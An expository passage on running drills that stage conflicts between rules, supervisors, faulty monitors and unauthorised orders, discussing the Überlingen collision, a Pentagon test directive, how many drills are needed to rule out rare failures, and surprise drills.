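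Ordinary training can omit conflicting instructions, as it did for the Boeing's crew near Überlingen. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests of weapons and certified training for operators. Both could include staged disagreements between a commander and a system, though the directive doesn't mention them.

Drills should vary both who is right and who is entitled to decide. If the supervisor were always right, technicians would learn to follow the supervisor, and the plant would not find out whether they knew the rule. Some drills should include a faulty monitor, some a mistaken supervisor, and a few an order from someone with no authority to give it. Observers should record separately whether the technician followed the rule and whether the result was good, so that the plant can distinguish a technician's mistake from a problem with the rule.

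If 30 technicians each face one staged conflict in a drill and all of them follow the rule, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. The plant would need about 300 drills without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Few plants have that many technicians, so drills are better at exposing common misunderstandings than at ruling out rare ones.

People also behave differently when they know they are in a drill, because no real batch is at risk and the supervisor giving the order may not seem serious. Surprise drills are more realistic, but a technician who has already received several staged orders may assume that a real one is staged too. The plant could reduce that risk by running surprise drills only when the real equipment shows no alarm, and by telling the technician it was a drill as soon as he or she commits to an action.
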